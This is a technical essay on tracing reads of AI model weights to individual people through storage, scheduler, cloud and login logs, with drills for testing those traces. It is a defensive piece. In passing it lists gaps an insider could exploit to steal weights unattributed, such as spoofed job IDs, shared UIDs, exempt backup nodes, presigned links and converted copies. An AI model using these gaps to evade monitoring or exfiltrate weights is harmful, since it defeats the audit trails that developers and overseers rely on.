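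The log was originally little use for attribution. *Lustre Audit with Changelogs* (Buisson, 2017), a presentation by an engineer at the storage company DDN, listed patches that would add the UID, group ID and client's network address to each entry and make it possible to record opens. Another patch would record a file's closing if the log already had its opening. This suggests that a default log shows who wrote a checkpoint but not who read it, even though closes are on the default list.

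With opens turned on, the entry for one of Maya's reads might look like this, shortened:

```
10OPEN 02:14:07.318226104 2026.11.07 t=[0x200000bd1:0x1a:0x0]
       u=5012:5012 nid=10.20.30.17@tcp m=r--
```

The entry contains a file identifier (`t`) instead of a name. Lustre can translate the identifier into a path while the file exists. The log's creation and deletion entries contain both, so a site should keep those too in case someone deletes the file. The identifier is better evidence than a path because it stays the same when someone renames the file or gives it a second name. The UID is no more reliable than in NFS, since it comes from the node unless the site uses Lustre's Kerberos support.

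While a file is open under a particular UID and group ID, Lustre also doesn't log further opens of the same kind under those IDs. This stops a parallel program from flooding the log, but the lost information can be important for attribution, even though Lustre's developers consider the loss insignificant. If all 64 nodes have the shards open at once, the log may contain only 280 open entries, each with the address of whichever node opened the file first. If Piotr opens a shell inside Maya's job and copies the shards while her program still has them open, the log won't show his opens, because they are also under her UID. In the shared Ray pool, where everybody's work runs under UID 6100, Lena could likewise read a file that Maya's task already had open without leaving an entry.

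An administrator can exempt whole groups of machines from the log. The manual suggests this for backup machines, which would otherwise fill the log. But a backup machine reads every file, including the weights, so someone could copy the weights from an exempt one without being logged. A site should leave the log on for any backup machine that can read the weights, or exclude the weights from ordinary backups.

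Lustre deletes log entries once every registered program has marked them as no longer needed. It also clears a program's entries when an administrator unregisters the program. The program that reads the log should therefore copy each entry to another machine before releasing it. MARK entries usually indicate that someone changed how the log was recording, so an investigator should look for them around the time of the read.

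### Putting the job ID on a read

Lustre's jobstats feature, which is off by default, can attach a job ID to file operations, so the investigator doesn't have to match them to jobs by node and time. An administrator tells Lustre which environment variable (a named value that a program inherits when it starts) contains the job ID. In Slurm, this is `SLURM_JOB_ID`. The node reads the variable from the process and sends its value to the server with each operation.

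If Maya's job is Slurm job 88213, her entries in the change log can then include `j=88213`. The data servers also count how many reads each job made and how many bytes it read. A site needs the change log to identify the files and the counts to measure how much each job read. By default, the servers drop a job's counts after ten minutes without activity, so the site has to collect them before then.

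A user can change `SLURM_JOB_ID`. If Piotr sets it to 88213 in his own program, Lustre will label his reads with Maya's job. The reads will still carry his UID, which won't match the owner of job 88213 in Slurm's accounting. If everyone in the pool shares one UID, there will be no mismatch to detect.

Lustre has a safer option for nodes that run one job at a time. It can apply one label to every process on the node, and Slurm can run a script as root before each job to set the label to the job's ID. Maya's program can't change the label. This suits large training jobs, which usually don't share nodes.

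Other cluster file systems have audit logs with similar gaps. WEKA's *Audit and forwarding management* says that auditing is off by default and that an administrator can turn on logging of opens separately from other operations. In IBM's Spectrum Scale, the OPEN event covers opening a file to read, write or create it, according to IBM's *File audit logging events' descriptions*, so the event's name alone doesn't prove that the file was read. IBM's *JSON attributes in file audit logging* lists one field for the node and another for the address of a remote NFS client. When a node serves files to other machines, an investigator needs the client's address, because the node field would presumably identify only that node.

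HPE's Ezmeral platform merges repeated operations over a 60-minute interval by default, according to HPE's *Common Features of Audit Logs for File System, Table, and Stream Operations*. Only root and the platform's own account can read its audit logs, but both can also delete them.

### Object stores

Cloud companies keep large files in object stores. A program reads all or part of an object by sending a web request, rather than opening it like a file. The request includes a credential that the cloud company checks, so a node can't simply supply somebody else's UID. However, the credential usually belongs to a role or service account rather than a person.

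Reads are also missing from the log by default. CloudTrail, the audit log for Amazon's S3 object store, classes reads of objects as data events. It records these only if the customer asks for them, and AWS charges extra, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events*. CloudTrail's built-in event history also omits them, so an investigator can't recover them later. AWS's *WKLD.07* advises customers to log data events for every bucket (a named store of objects) that contains sensitive or business-critical data. Customers can limit the cost with filters that select particular events, according to AWS's *Logging data events*.

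Suppose Maya's training job reads its checkpoint from S3. The event could look like this, shortened:

```json
{
  "eventTime": "2026-11-07T02:14:07Z",
  "eventName": "GetObject",
  "userIdentity": {
    "type": "AssumedRole",
    "arn": "arn:aws:sts::123456789012:assumed-role/train/job-8841",
    "sessionContext": {
      "sessionIssuer": {"type": "Role", "userName": "train"},
      "sourceIdentity": "maya@lab.example"
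    }
  },
  "requestParameters": {"bucketName": "lab-weights",
                        "key": "model-7/shard-017"}
}
```

The field called `userName` contains the name of the role, not of a user. In one of AWS's own examples the role is called Alice, and a reader could easily take her for the person who made the request. A person can appear in these places instead:

- **The session name** is the last part of `arn`, here `job-8841`. Whoever starts the session normally chooses it. For a program that gets its role from the machine it runs on, it is usually the machine's ID, which leads to a node but not a person.
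- **The source identity** contains Maya's name if the login system set it, even after a move to another role, as the security company Red Canary confirmed in a test. However, CloudTrail omits it from some actions that AWS services carry out for a user, as described in AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles*.
- **The `onBehalfOf` field** appears when a service uses trusted identity propagation. In the example in AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*, it contains a long identifier instead of a name, so the site needs its directory records to translate it.
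- **The `invokedByDelegate` field** sounds as if it should identify a person, but it contains the account number of an outside company that the customer has allowed to act for it.

If none of these fields helps, the investigator has to find the separate event in which someone assumed the role. For people who log in through their employer's login service, that event can be traced back to their login there. For other callers, AWS says it may lead only to an AWS service or to the account the user came from.

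The log can also show the wrong person. Someone with permission to read an object can create a presigned link, a web address that lets anyone who has it download the object for a limited time. CloudTrail attributes the download to whoever signed the link. An investigator can recognize these requests because the log records that the signature was in the web address.

Google and Microsoft use different field names, but neither records reads of stored objects by default.

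| Object store | Logs reads by default | Where a person can appear |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon S3 | No | Session name, `sourceIdentity`, `onBehalfOf` |
| Google Cloud Storage | No | `principalEmail`; if the person obtained a token for a service account, `serviceAccountDelegationInfo` |
| Azure Blob Storage | No | `RequesterUpn` for a person who used their own login; for a managed identity, only that account's ID |

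Azure's log is least helpful when a job uses the storage account's key, because it then records the client's address and the use of a key, but not who made the request.

### Caches, copies and weights in memory

Even a complete storage log can lead to the wrong job, because jobs can read the weights from more than one storage layer. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) describes how AI data centres often keep most of their data in object storage and use faster file systems and local disks for data in demand.

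On many nodes, a caching program presents a bucket as an ordinary directory and keeps recently used files on a local disk. It fetches files with its own credential. If it fetches shards for Maya's job at 02:14, the storage log shows a read by an account such as `node-cache`, and only the time links that read to her job. If Piotr's job uses the same shards at 09:30, the program may serve them from the local disk, leaving no record of his read in the storage log. To attribute both reads, the caching program has to log the UID and job behind every request, including those it answers from the local disk.

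Copying the weights under another name also hides later reads. If Maya's job copies the checkpoint to `/scratch/tmp7`, an alert on the original directory won't fire when someone reads the copy. In S3, someone can copy an object without downloading it, and the log records this as `CopyObject`, so a search for `GetObject` misses it. A site can find exact copies by comparing checksums, which are short values computed from a file's contents, but this fails if someone converts the weights first. For example, storing each number in half as many bits shrinks 1.4 TB to 0.7 TB and changes the checksums but barely changes the model.

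A second job can then take the copy. Suppose Maya's job converts the checkpoint for a legitimate reason and writes the result to a shared directory at 03:00. At 04:00, Piotr's job reads it and sends it out of the cluster. The log for the original files identifies only Maya. To identify Piotr, the investigator has to list every file that job 88213 created after 02:14 and then find out who opened those files. Lustre's default log can provide the list of files, but not who opened them.

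For this reason, a site should treat any directory that a weight-reading job can write to as if it held weights, and log opens there as well. It should also keep a register of known copies and record which file each one came from. Guo and Tomlinson similarly suggest using the access and version history of models to trace where they came from and to detect unusual activity.

Some copies of the weights don't come from storage. A training job has the newest weights in memory and could save a second checkpoint somewhere else without opening the first. When a job loads a model, one node may read the files and send them to the other 63 over the cluster's network. The storage log then shows 280 opens from one machine, although 64 machines have the weights.

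On an inference server, the weights may have been in memory for days, and someone with root access can copy them from the running program. Guo and Tomlinson also warn that if a system doesn't properly clear an accelerator's memory after a task, the next user may be able to read what was left. To investigate such cases, a site needs a record of which model was loaded on which node, for how long, and who had shell or administrative access to that node during that time.

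### Logging 17,920 opens

If every node opens every shard, one load of the model produces 17,920 opens. In Buisson's tests, reading 10,000 files added 20,000 entries to Lustre's log and about 2.3 MB. He advises planning for 125 bytes per entry. At that size, even if Lustre recorded every open and close separately, one load would add about 4.5 MB to the log, compared with the 89.6 TB of weights the nodes would read.

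Speed is a bigger concern than space. With 32 client machines generating as much work as they could, the metadata server's storage reached its limit, and when auditing was on, the log was the bottleneck. For workloads that constantly open and create files, Buisson recommends keeping the log on a separate device or in memory. The separate device is better for evidence because a crash could erase a log held in memory. Loading 280 large files doesn't involve constantly opening files, unlike training on millions of small images, where nobody needs a record of each image.

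The best solution is therefore to log opens of the we ​​ight files but not of the training data. Lustre's list of recorded events is set separately for each metadata target (a unit of the metadata servers' storage), so a site can put the weights on a separate target and record opens only there. A lab that loads its model 100 times a day would produce about 450 MB of log daily, or 164 GB a year, which is small enough to keep in full.

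Object stores produce far more entries, since a program often fetches a large object in parts. If it requests 8 MB at a time, a 5 GB shard takes 625 requests and all 280 shards take 175,000, so 64 nodes that each load every shard make 11.2 million. At 1.5 KB per entry, one load creates almost 17 GB of logs. Jobs may load the model again after a failure, and in the largest AI data centres hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson. A site with weights in an object store will probably have to summarize its logs.

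A summary should have one line for each process on each node. Here are three lines from such a summary, simplified:

```
job=88213 node=n18 process=51977 uid=5012 files=280 opens=280 02:14:07-02:19:40
job=88213 node=n19 process=50342 uid=5012 files=280 opens=280 02:14:08-02:19:44
job=88213 node=n19 process=61120 uid=5012 files=280 opens=280 02:31:15-02:52:03
```

A second process on n19 opened every shard twelve minutes after the job had finished loading. It may be a restart or Piotr's shell. If the site had kept only a total for the job, it would have 18,200 opens instead of 17,920, and few people would notice. The extra read might not show up in the number of bytes sent by storage either, since the node could have supplied part of the files from its own memory. The process IDs have to come from the node, because neither S3 nor the standard Lustre entry contains them.

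A site should always keep the full entry, rather than a summary, for each refused open, each read from outside a known job, each file created, renamed or copied where weights are stored, and each change to the logging settings. These events are rare compared with ordinary loads, and an investigator will look for them first.

### Why NIST ranks storage and compute nodes last

An administrator who follows NIST's advice for HPC clusters may do the opposite of this. In the May 2025 draft of the security overlay, Guo and colleagues advise sites to keep the most detailed logs on the management machines, followed by the login nodes, storage and, last, the compute nodes. The order comes from guidance by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, on a 2021 White House memorandum about logging. The final version of the overlay may have changed this order.

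The draft's reasons are practical. Parallel programs make many machines log the same event, and the volume can slow the cluster or grow fast enough to overflow the logging system. Compute nodes without disks have nowhere to store entries if the central log stops working, so they depend on administrators noticing the failure promptly.

This order suits a search for outside intruders, who often try to gain administrative control and so leave traces on the management machines. It works badly for an insider who is allowed to read the weights and never touches those machines, because the only unusual events are then on the compute nodes and the storage, where the site has logged least.

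In NIST's newer draft on AI data centres, published in July 2026, Guo and Tomlinson instead argue that because AI systems constantly change, they need automatic, real-time logging wherever data is handled. The records should follow data from its arrival to its effect on a model's weights. Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents among the possible insiders. They also want the logging not to slow down computing, which they acknowledge is a significant engineering challenge. The draft offers basic recommendations as a foundation for later guidelines, so it doesn't yet specify what a log entry for a read should contain.

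The two drafts conflict less than they appear to. The earlier one also tells sites to decide how much to log based on risk, and to set retention by how sensitive and useful the logs are. So a site can log little about storage in general and still record every open of a weight file.

On 22 May 2026, 18 days after Guo and colleagues released the final overlay, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026) rescinded the memorandum behind the ranking. Vought, the director of the White House Office of Management and Budget, wrote that keeping vast quantities of logs "without clear utility" had not been feasible or cost-effective for most agencies.

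The replacement memorandum still requires federal agencies to log enough to show which identity performed an operation, which items it accessed, and how much data an incident affected. These are the right facts for tracing a read of model weights, although the identity can be a service account rather than a person. The memorandum asks for guidance that puts the most valuable assets first instead of ranking parts of a cluster. According to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*, CISA published that guidance in August 2026 and encourages critical infrastructure operators to use it too. The memorandum binds only agencies and those who run systems for them, and it exempts national security systems.

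### Limits on access and duties to log it

Rules for AI developers mostly limit who can read model weights. They rarely require a record of who did.

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop, from amateurs at level one to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states at level five. Its main recommendations include keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems and reducing how many people can access them. Both make tracing easier because there are fewer systems and people to check. But a developer could monitor those systems with a log that records only service accounts, which wouldn't show who launched the job that read the weights.

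RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* shows the same imbalance. Its list for the design phase of an AI system has many limits on access, such as role-based permissions, encryption, and multi-factor authentication for cloud data. It has fewer controls on records. Under these, developers should monitor sensitive data for unauthorized access or anomalies, and keep backups of logs that nobody can change. The list sets a retention period of 90 days for records of who entered the building, but none for records of who read the weights.

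*Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a review of existing standards by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, also concentrates on protection. It recommends that developers treat checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system, with strong access and integrity controls. A site that applied this literally would log reads of checkpoints as carefully as it logs the use of root, which is a sensible rule.

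The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to requiring useful records. Its safety and security chapter applies to developers of the most capable models who sign it. The recommended measures include a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device, and a review, at least every six months, of which people and software have access. Developers may use other measures that achieve the same security. The register would help an investigator find copies of the weights, but it doesn't record who read them.

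California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer, including by insiders. Developers must also report certain incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, including unauthorized access to weights, but only if it results in death or injury. The law doesn't require developers to log reads of the weights, though a developer without such a log could struggle to discover an incident.

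Developers' own frameworks and announcements have also emphasized limits. When Anthropic first applied its stricter ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it said it required two people to authorize access to weights and restricted how much data could leave its systems. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework used RAND's levels to recommend how well to secure models with particular dangerous capabilities. Developers revise these documents often, so an auditor should check the version in force. A two-person rule can produce excellent evidence, since each approval could record two names and a reason, but only if the system stores the approval with the ID of the job that used it.

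| Document | Limits on access | Records of access |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's baseline, design phase | Roles, encryption, multi-factor authentication | Monitoring for anomalies; unchangeable backups of logs |
| EU Code of Practice | Only necessary people and software | Register of locations; alerts on some copying; review of who has access |
| SB 53 | Developers must publish how they protect weights | None for reads; reports of some serious incidents |
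| Vought's memorandum | None | Identity used and items accessed, for federal systems |

An organisation that wants to trace reads to people therefore has to write its own requirement. The requirement could be to record the job, node, process, account and requester whenever a process opens a weight file or receives weights from another machine. It should cover every copy of the weights, and somebody should get an alert if the records stop.

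## Joining the records and testing the trace

An investigator traces a read by joining the storage log to the other logs, one pair of records at a time, using a value that both records share as the key. The read at 02:14 needs six joins on a Slurm cluster and five on Kubernetes.

### The trace on Slurm

Suppose the lab's storage system and nodes both log file openings, and the login service gives Maya a new SSH certificate whenever she signs in. The investigator starts with the storage system's entry and works backwards. These records are simplified, times are in UTC, and each arrow marks the key that leads to the next record.

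```
1 storage        7 Nov 02:14:07  open shard-017  uid=5012  client=10.20.30.17
    -> client address (n17), time and file
2 node n17       7 Nov 02:14:07  open shard-017  uid=5012  process=51204  job=88213
    -> job ID and time
3 accounting     job=88213  uid=5012  nodes=n[1-64]  exclusive=NODE
                 submit=6 Nov 18:05:11  start=7 Nov 02:10:02
                 admincomment=login2:20417
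    -> login node, process number of the shell, and time
4 login2         6 Nov 18:05:11  run sbatch  parent=20417  login-uid=5012  session=318
    -> session number
5 login2         6 Nov 17:52:03  login maya  session=318  certificate=70412
    -> certificate number
6 login service  6 Nov 17:51:40  issue certificate=70412  user=maya@lab.example
                 device=LT-0412
    -> device number
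7 inventory      LT-0412  laptop  holder=Maya  since=3 Feb 2025
```

The UID is a useful check on the chain. It is 5012 in each of the first four records. A different UID in any of them would mean that a join was wrong or somebody had changed accounts.

The join from the accounting row to the login node is most likely to be missing. SchedMD's *sacct*, the manual for Slurm's accounting query, lists no field for the submitting machine or its session. The `scontrol` command displays both while the job is still in the controller's memory, but Taylor (2024), in *AllocNode:Sid in scontrol but not sacct?*, could find no way to query them afterwards. In this example, a script on the controller copies both values into the `AdminComment` field, which only administrators, root and SlurmUser can set. Without such a script, the investigator has to search every login node for an sbatch process under UID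 5012 at 18:05:11.

The submitting machine isn't always a login node. In SchedMD's *Discrepancy between partition requested by a job and node allocated* (2021), an administrator mistook the submitting machine for the one that would run the job, then learned that a user had submitted the job from node502. If one of Maya's jobs submitted another, the investigator has to trace the first job to find the login.

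### The trace on Kubernetes

```
1 storage        7 Nov 02:14:07  open shard-017  uid=1000  client=10.20.30.17
    -> client address (n17), time and file
2 node n17       7 Nov 02:14:07  open shard-017  process=51204  pod=f31a77de
    -> pod identifier
3 audit log      6 Nov 18:05:11  create pod=f31a77de  owner=8c1f0b52
                 by=job-controller
    -> job identifier
4 audit log      6 Nov 18:05:11  create job=8c1f0b52  by=maya@lab.example
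                 login-session=7f3e
    -> login session
5 login service  6 Nov 17:51:40  sign-in maya@lab.example  login-session=7f3e
                 device=LT-0412
    -> device number
6 inventory      LT-0412  laptop  holder=Maya  since=3 Feb 2025
```

The joins in the middle of this chain are more reliable than Slurm's because Kubernetes doesn't reuse pod and job identifiers, so matching them doesn't depend on the time. But the UID can't be used as a check, because 1000 is just the number the container image happened to use.

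The audit log includes the login session's ID only if the user's token contains it and the administrator has set the API server to copy it. Access tokens from Entra, Microsoft's login service, contain a session ID and a unique ID for each token. Entra's sign-in log contains both, along with a device ID if the organisation has registered the device. Before these shared identifiers existed, analysts relied on complex joins, "often with limited accuracy", according to Microsoft. Microsoft's email, file-sharing and chat services also log the identifiers, but a cluster's administrator has to set this up. If the audit log has only Maya's username, an investigator may not be able to tell which of her devices she used.

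### What breaks a join

If clocks disagree, a read can be matched to the wrong job. Suppose Piotr's job ran on n17 until 02:09:50, twelve seconds before Maya's started there. If the storage server's clock is five minutes slow, it records her read at 02:09:07, when Piotr's job was still running. Under Slurm, the UID would reveal the mistake, but nothing in the storage entry would reveal it in a shared pool or on Kubernetes with UID 1000 in every container.

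Time zones cause the same trouble. *Security Service Challenges* (Gabriel, 2008) describes an exercise on the European research grid in 2005 and 2006 in which the organisers gave times in UTC without making that clear enough, and the difference badly misled one site at first. Local time can also repeat. On 25 October 2026, clocks in most of Europe went back from 03:00 to 02:00, so 02:14 occurred twice. A site should keep all its logs in UTC and record how far each machine's clock is from a common time server. If a read falls within that margin of a job's start or end, the investigator should treat the join as uncertain.

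When two of Maya's jobs share a node, the storage entry matches both jobs. The accounting row's `Exclusive` field shows whether jobs could share the node. `NODE` means the job had the machine to itself, `USER` means only the same person's jobs could share it, and `NO` means the job didn't require exclusive use. If jobs did share the node, only the node's record of which process belonged to which job can tell them apart.

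The search can also miss the right job. SchedMD warns that a search by node returns only jobs that started within the specified period. If an investigator searches from 02:00 to 03:00, the results will include Maya's job but not a six-week run that was already on the node. The search period should therefore begin before the read by at least the site's maximum job run time.

Slurm job IDs repeat because the counter goes back to 1 after it reaches its maximum. Stanford Sherlock's *Back to job #1, thrice* (2025) reports that this happened on Stanford's cluster in 2020, 2022 and 2025. The last time, the counter had reached 67,043,327. A site that runs jobs at that pace and keeps its accounting records for three years will have unrelated jobs with the same ID.

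One job can also have several runs. In SchedMD's *Node used for job not reflected in sacct*, a staff member started job 8573 on node10, requeued it and let it run again on node11. By default, sacct then listed only node11. An investigator looking into a read from node10 could wrongly conclude that the job never ran there. The `--duplicates` option shows both runs, and the submission time or Slurm's newer identifier, the SLUID, can distinguish records that share a job ID.

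If a UID has been reused, the investigator needs the directory as it stood on the night of the read. By default, sacct displays the UID stored with the job. Its `--use-local-uid` option looks up the username's current UID instead, so an investigator should leave it off.

On Kubernetes, deleting pods can break joins that worked while the pods existed. While train-7b is running, anyone with access can look up which pod is on n17 and which job owns it. After the pods are gone, the investigator has only the logs. If the node logged a pod's network address instead of its identifier, another pod may have received that address since. The node should therefore log the pod's identifier at the time of the read.

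Most joins fail when the records share no key. Hsu, Korchuganova and colleagues (2025), in *Data Management System Analysis for Distributed Computing Workloads*, tried to match file transfers at ATLAS, one of the physics grid's experiments, to the jobs that needed them. The transfer records contain no job ID, so the researchers compared file names, datasets, sizes, locations and times. Over eight days in April 2025, about 1.59 million transfers had at least a task number, which identifies a group of jobs. Strict matching linked 1.92 percent of these transfers to a job, and the loosest rules linked 3.82 percent.

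These figures somewhat exaggerate the problem. More than half of the transfers were for centrally run production work, and none of those matched, apparently because the researchers had collected only users' jobs. Strict matching still linked only about 4 percent of the remaining transfers. It linked 95 percent of the uploads from users' jobs but only 8 percent of the downloads made before a job started, which are the closest equivalent to loading a checkpoint. Hsu and colleagues wanted to make the system faster rather than identify anyone, but an investigator with the same records would face the same gap.

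The remedy is to build a join key into the records from the start. Globus, a service that moves research data between institutions, gives each session a unique reference and includes it in the record of every operation in that session. It also records the session's time in UTC.

### How long a read stays traceable

Suppose a site keeps its storage logs for 30 days, its login logs for 90 days and its job accounting records for a year. An investigator can trace a read of the weights to a person for only 30 days. After that, the remaining records show who logged in and which jobs ran, but not which jobs opened the weights.

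The login log can trace reads less far back than its retention period suggests, because the login happens before the read. Suppose a user submits a job from a session that is already three days old, and the job waits three days in the queue, runs for six weeks, and reads a checkpoint on its last day. The login record is then about 48 days old when the read happens.

| Log | Kept for | Age of the entry at the time of the read | Time left after the read |
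|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 30 days | 0 days | 30 days |
| Login | 90 days | 48 days | 42 days |
| Accounting | 365 days | 45 days | 320 days |

If the site kept its storage logs for a year and changed nothing else, it could trace this read for 42 days instead of 30. To trace it for a year, the site would have to keep login records for 413 days.

Privacy rules may not allow a site to keep everybody's logins for that long. The site can instead join the records every night, while they all still exist, and keep the result only for jobs that opened a weight file. It should also keep the original log lines for those jobs, so that someone can check the join after the full logs expire.

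Grid operators in South East Europe ran test jobs in January 2007 but didn't ask the sites about them until about three months later. By then, most of the sites had no logs left, according to EGEE's *Security Service Challenges* (2007), a set of regional reports from the European grid project of the time.

### How losses multiply

Each join also fails some of the time while the logs still exist, for example because a collector was down or a field was empty. Suppose the investigator can get from the storage entry to the node's process in 98 percent of cases, from there to the job in 95 percent, from the job to the login session in 90 percent, and from the session to the person in 99 percent. If the failures are independent, the share of reads that reach a person is

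0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.83

so about one read in six can't be traced, although no single join fails more than one time in ten. Independence matters less here than it might seem. If the failures never coincided, the share would be 82 percent, and if they overlapped as much as possible, it would be 90 percent.

The weakest join is the one to improve, because raising it from 90 percent to 99 would bring the total to 91 percent, while making the first join perfect would bring it only to 85 percent.

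A site should calculate these rates per job, not per file opening. When 64 nodes each open 280 shards, losing a few hundred storage entries does little harm because the remaining entries lead to the same job, but losing one login record affects all 17,920 openings.

These rates are also averages for ordinary work. A thief who knows that one login node doesn't send its logs anywhere will choose that node.

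### What happened when grid operators tested it

The physics grid has tested its traces for two decades because a job there may pass through several organisations. In the first exercise, the organisers gave each site a time range, a machine and a UID, and asked for the submitter's certificate, the submitting machine, the program's name and the exact time it ran. Gabriel reports that the organisers challenged 129 sites and that responses took between 2 and 363 hours, though nobody had told the sites to treat the test as urgent.

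The second exercise, in 2007, most resembles tracing a read of model weights. A test job carried out seven storage operations, and each site had to reconstruct them from its logs. EGEE reports that no site in the region CERN coordinated had turned on enough logging to identify all seven. Of the 22 Italian sites that completed the exercise, only three identified the deletion of a file. One Italian site said it had lost its logs. Storage software has improved since, but later exercises have mostly left out storage. When a member of the grid's traceability group suggested a new storage challenge in 2017, participants expected it to be technically harder than one for computing, according to WLCG.

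In 2016, the same group had asked the four large experiments to assess how hard it would be to find the job and the user, given a machine and a time. ALICE picked a machine and a three-hour period at random and found ten jobs and three users in about two hours. ATLAS and LHCb described what their systems could look up, and LHCb said it kept its logs for weeks. WLCG recorded that CMS had not found time for the test. From this first assessment, WLCG concluded that the experiments stored enough data to find the user behind an incident, though searching it took time and effort.

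A more realistic test in March 2019 gave a worse result. EGI, the federation of computing centres that succeeded the earlier European project, ran it with LHCb at 62 sites. The organisers acted as if they had stolen a user's certificate and used it to submit harmless imitations of malware, both directly and through LHCb's own system. According to *SSC-19.03 EGI Security Service Challenge (mars 2019)* (2019), an account by CC-IN2P3, a French computing centre that took part, this was the first of these challenges to include an experiment to test the tracing of pilot jobs.

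The jobs went out on 11 March. On 15 March, one site reported that the user behind them was the "Pilot submitter", the account that ran LHCb's pilots for everybody. At 15:15, the organisers announced an incident to all sites. The timeline from EGI CSIRT (2019), the federation's security team, shows that some sites had suspended the account by 15:20 and realised an hour later that they had shut out the whole experiment. These sites had traced the jobs correctly within their own records, but the name they needed was in LHCb's records.

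*Traceability Update* (Brillault, 2019) also reports that LHCb had missing procedures and wrong contact details and hadn't kept its logs long enough, and that some sites didn't know how to investigate a malicious job. In a separate exercise between EGI and OSG, the US consortium, neither the sites nor the experiment could identify the malicious jobs. The self-assessment had found none of these problems. It checked whether people who knew the system could find the data, while the exercises also tested whether the right people would receive the question, understand it and still have the logs.

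EGI ran another large challenge in 2023, this time with CMS at 58 centres. Crooks, Gabriel and Ellis (2023), in *Security Service Challenge SSC-23.03, challenging incident response of CMS resources*, report that the two people coordinating the response were too few. Problems with contact details again made it harder to identify the participating sites. Virtual machines also kept running well after the login service had cancelled the identity that started them. The exercise measured how quickly sites responded, stopped the programs and suspended the accounts. It excluded storage, so it adds little evidence about tracing reads. A narrower challenge in January 2025 tested only communications, according to the agenda of CERN's *Joint CSIRT meeting*.

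Regular testing seems to help. Doidge and Crooks (2026), in *GridPP Site Security Survey*, asked 17 UK grid sites to score themselves from 0 to 3. Fifteen sites gave themselves the top score for security contacts, which EGI tests regularly. None did for central logging, and eight gave themselves a 2, the usual target. All the sites had once had central logging, but it had decayed at some of them, and the rule that they keep logs for at least 90 days wasn't well known. Because the sites scored themselves, the true state of the logs could be worse.

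### A drill for a laboratory

A lab can test its own traces the same way, and has the advantage of controlling all the records. Someone outside the tracing team should run the drill as follows.

1. **List the jobs that read weights** over the whole period for which the lab says it can trace them. Draw jobs at random from this list, then one read from each. Drawing from all file openings would mostly select the largest jobs.
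2. **Plant some reads.** A draw from the storage log can't include a read that the log missed. Volunteers should therefore open harmless test files, stored and logged like weights, by every route that people use, such as batch jobs, notebooks, pipelines, shared pools and shells in running pods. UK grid operators planned something similar in 2006, in which a randomly selected person would write a file to a site's storage, according to GridPP's *Security Service Challenges*.
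3. **Keep the answers from the tracing team.** WLCG noted in 2017 that the submitter has to be unknown to the people being tested. For planted reads, the organiser has a sealed list. For real ones, the organiser asks the person named by the team whether the job was theirs and checks the answer against the job's script and output.
4. **Send an alert** with only what an investigator would have at the start.
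5. **Record the result and the time taken.** The result is the right person, the wrong person, only an account, or nothing. For every trace that doesn't reach the right person, the organiser should also record which join failed.

Epting, Hoeft and Hemberger (2007), in *Security Service Challenges in the context of EGEE*, reproduce the alerts from the early grid exercises, which separate what is known from the evidence sought. A version for a lab could look like this:

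```
KNOWN
  file      model-7/shard-017
  time      2026-11-07 02:14:07 UTC
  client    10.20.30.17
SOUGHT
  1. The job and process that read the file
  2. The person who submitted the job, and the account it ran under
  3. The login session and device used to submit it
  4. The log line that supports each answer
```

The team should use only the logs and its normal access. If someone solves a case by remembering that Maya was training a model that week, the lab learns nothing about its records.

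If the team traces all 59 reads in a drill, the lab can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 5 percent of such traces fail. If 5 percent did fail, the chance of 59 successes in a row would be 0.95 to the power of 59, or 4.8 percent. With 58 reads it would be 5.1 percent, so 59 is the fewest reads that give 95 percent confidence.

If one of the 59 traces fails, the lab can claim only that fewer than about 8 percent fail. To support the original claim with one failure, it needs 93 reads. To support a failure rate below 1 percent, it needs 299 successes without a failure. Smaller drills can be badly misleading, because a lab whose traces succeed 83 percent of the time would still get ten out of ten about 15 percent of the time.

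The calculation assumes that the reads are a random sample and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. Fifty-nine reads from the same afternoon would mostly test whether the logging worked that afternoon. The result also applies only to the mix of jobs in the sample. If three of the 59 came from notebooks, the drill provides almost no evidence about notebooks. The organiser should therefore report planted reads separately from random ones.

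At the pace of ALICE's test, 59 traces would take 118 hours, or about three weeks of one person's work. A lab might run all 59 once a year and plant one read on each route every month. A single read can show that a route has stopped leaving a trace, though it can't establish a success rate. Brillault proposed a similarly small test for the grid, with one malicious job for each experiment, because the 2019 challenge had taken so much effort.

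### What an outside reviewer should ask to see

A reviewer should ask for evidence that the trace works, because a logging policy shows only what the site intended. These requests should take a day or two:

- **A live trace.** The reviewer picks a read from the storage log and watches the team trace it. A second read should be nearly as old as the lab says it can trace.
- **The oldest entry in every log.** This shows how long the site really keeps each one. The reviewer can then repeat the retention calculation for the longest job the site allows.
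- **A table of keys for each route by which people start jobs.** For every pair of records, it should name the field that joins them. Where the only key is the time, the reviewer should ask how far the clocks have drifted in the past year.
- **The full results of the last drill**, including the failures, the times, how the organiser chose the reads and what the lab has repaired since. A perfect score on reads that the tracing team chose for itself is worth very little.
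- **A list of interruptions.** The site should know when each log stopped, for how long, and who noticed. If the list is empty, the reviewer should ask the team to stop one node's log and see whether an alert arrives.
- **A message to the security contact**, sent without warning at an inconvenient hour.

If the lab doesn't want to show an outside reviewer its researchers' names, it can replace each name with a code, as long as each person has the same code in every record. The reviewer can then check every join and ask to meet the people behind one or two of the codes to confirm that they submitted the jobs.

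## When the trace names the wrong person

The trace of the 02:14 read ended at LT-0412, a laptop that the inventory lists as Maya's. Every record in that trace can be correct even if somebody else launched the job. Drills on ordinary jobs don't measure this risk well, because thieves, unlike ordinary users, have a reason to hide their identity by using someone else's credential. Suppose a lab runs 10,000 jobs, 20 of them on borrowed credentials, and five of the 10,000 are thefts, including three of those 20. Traces would name the right person for 99.8 percent of the jobs but for only two of the five thefts.

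### From the laptop to a person

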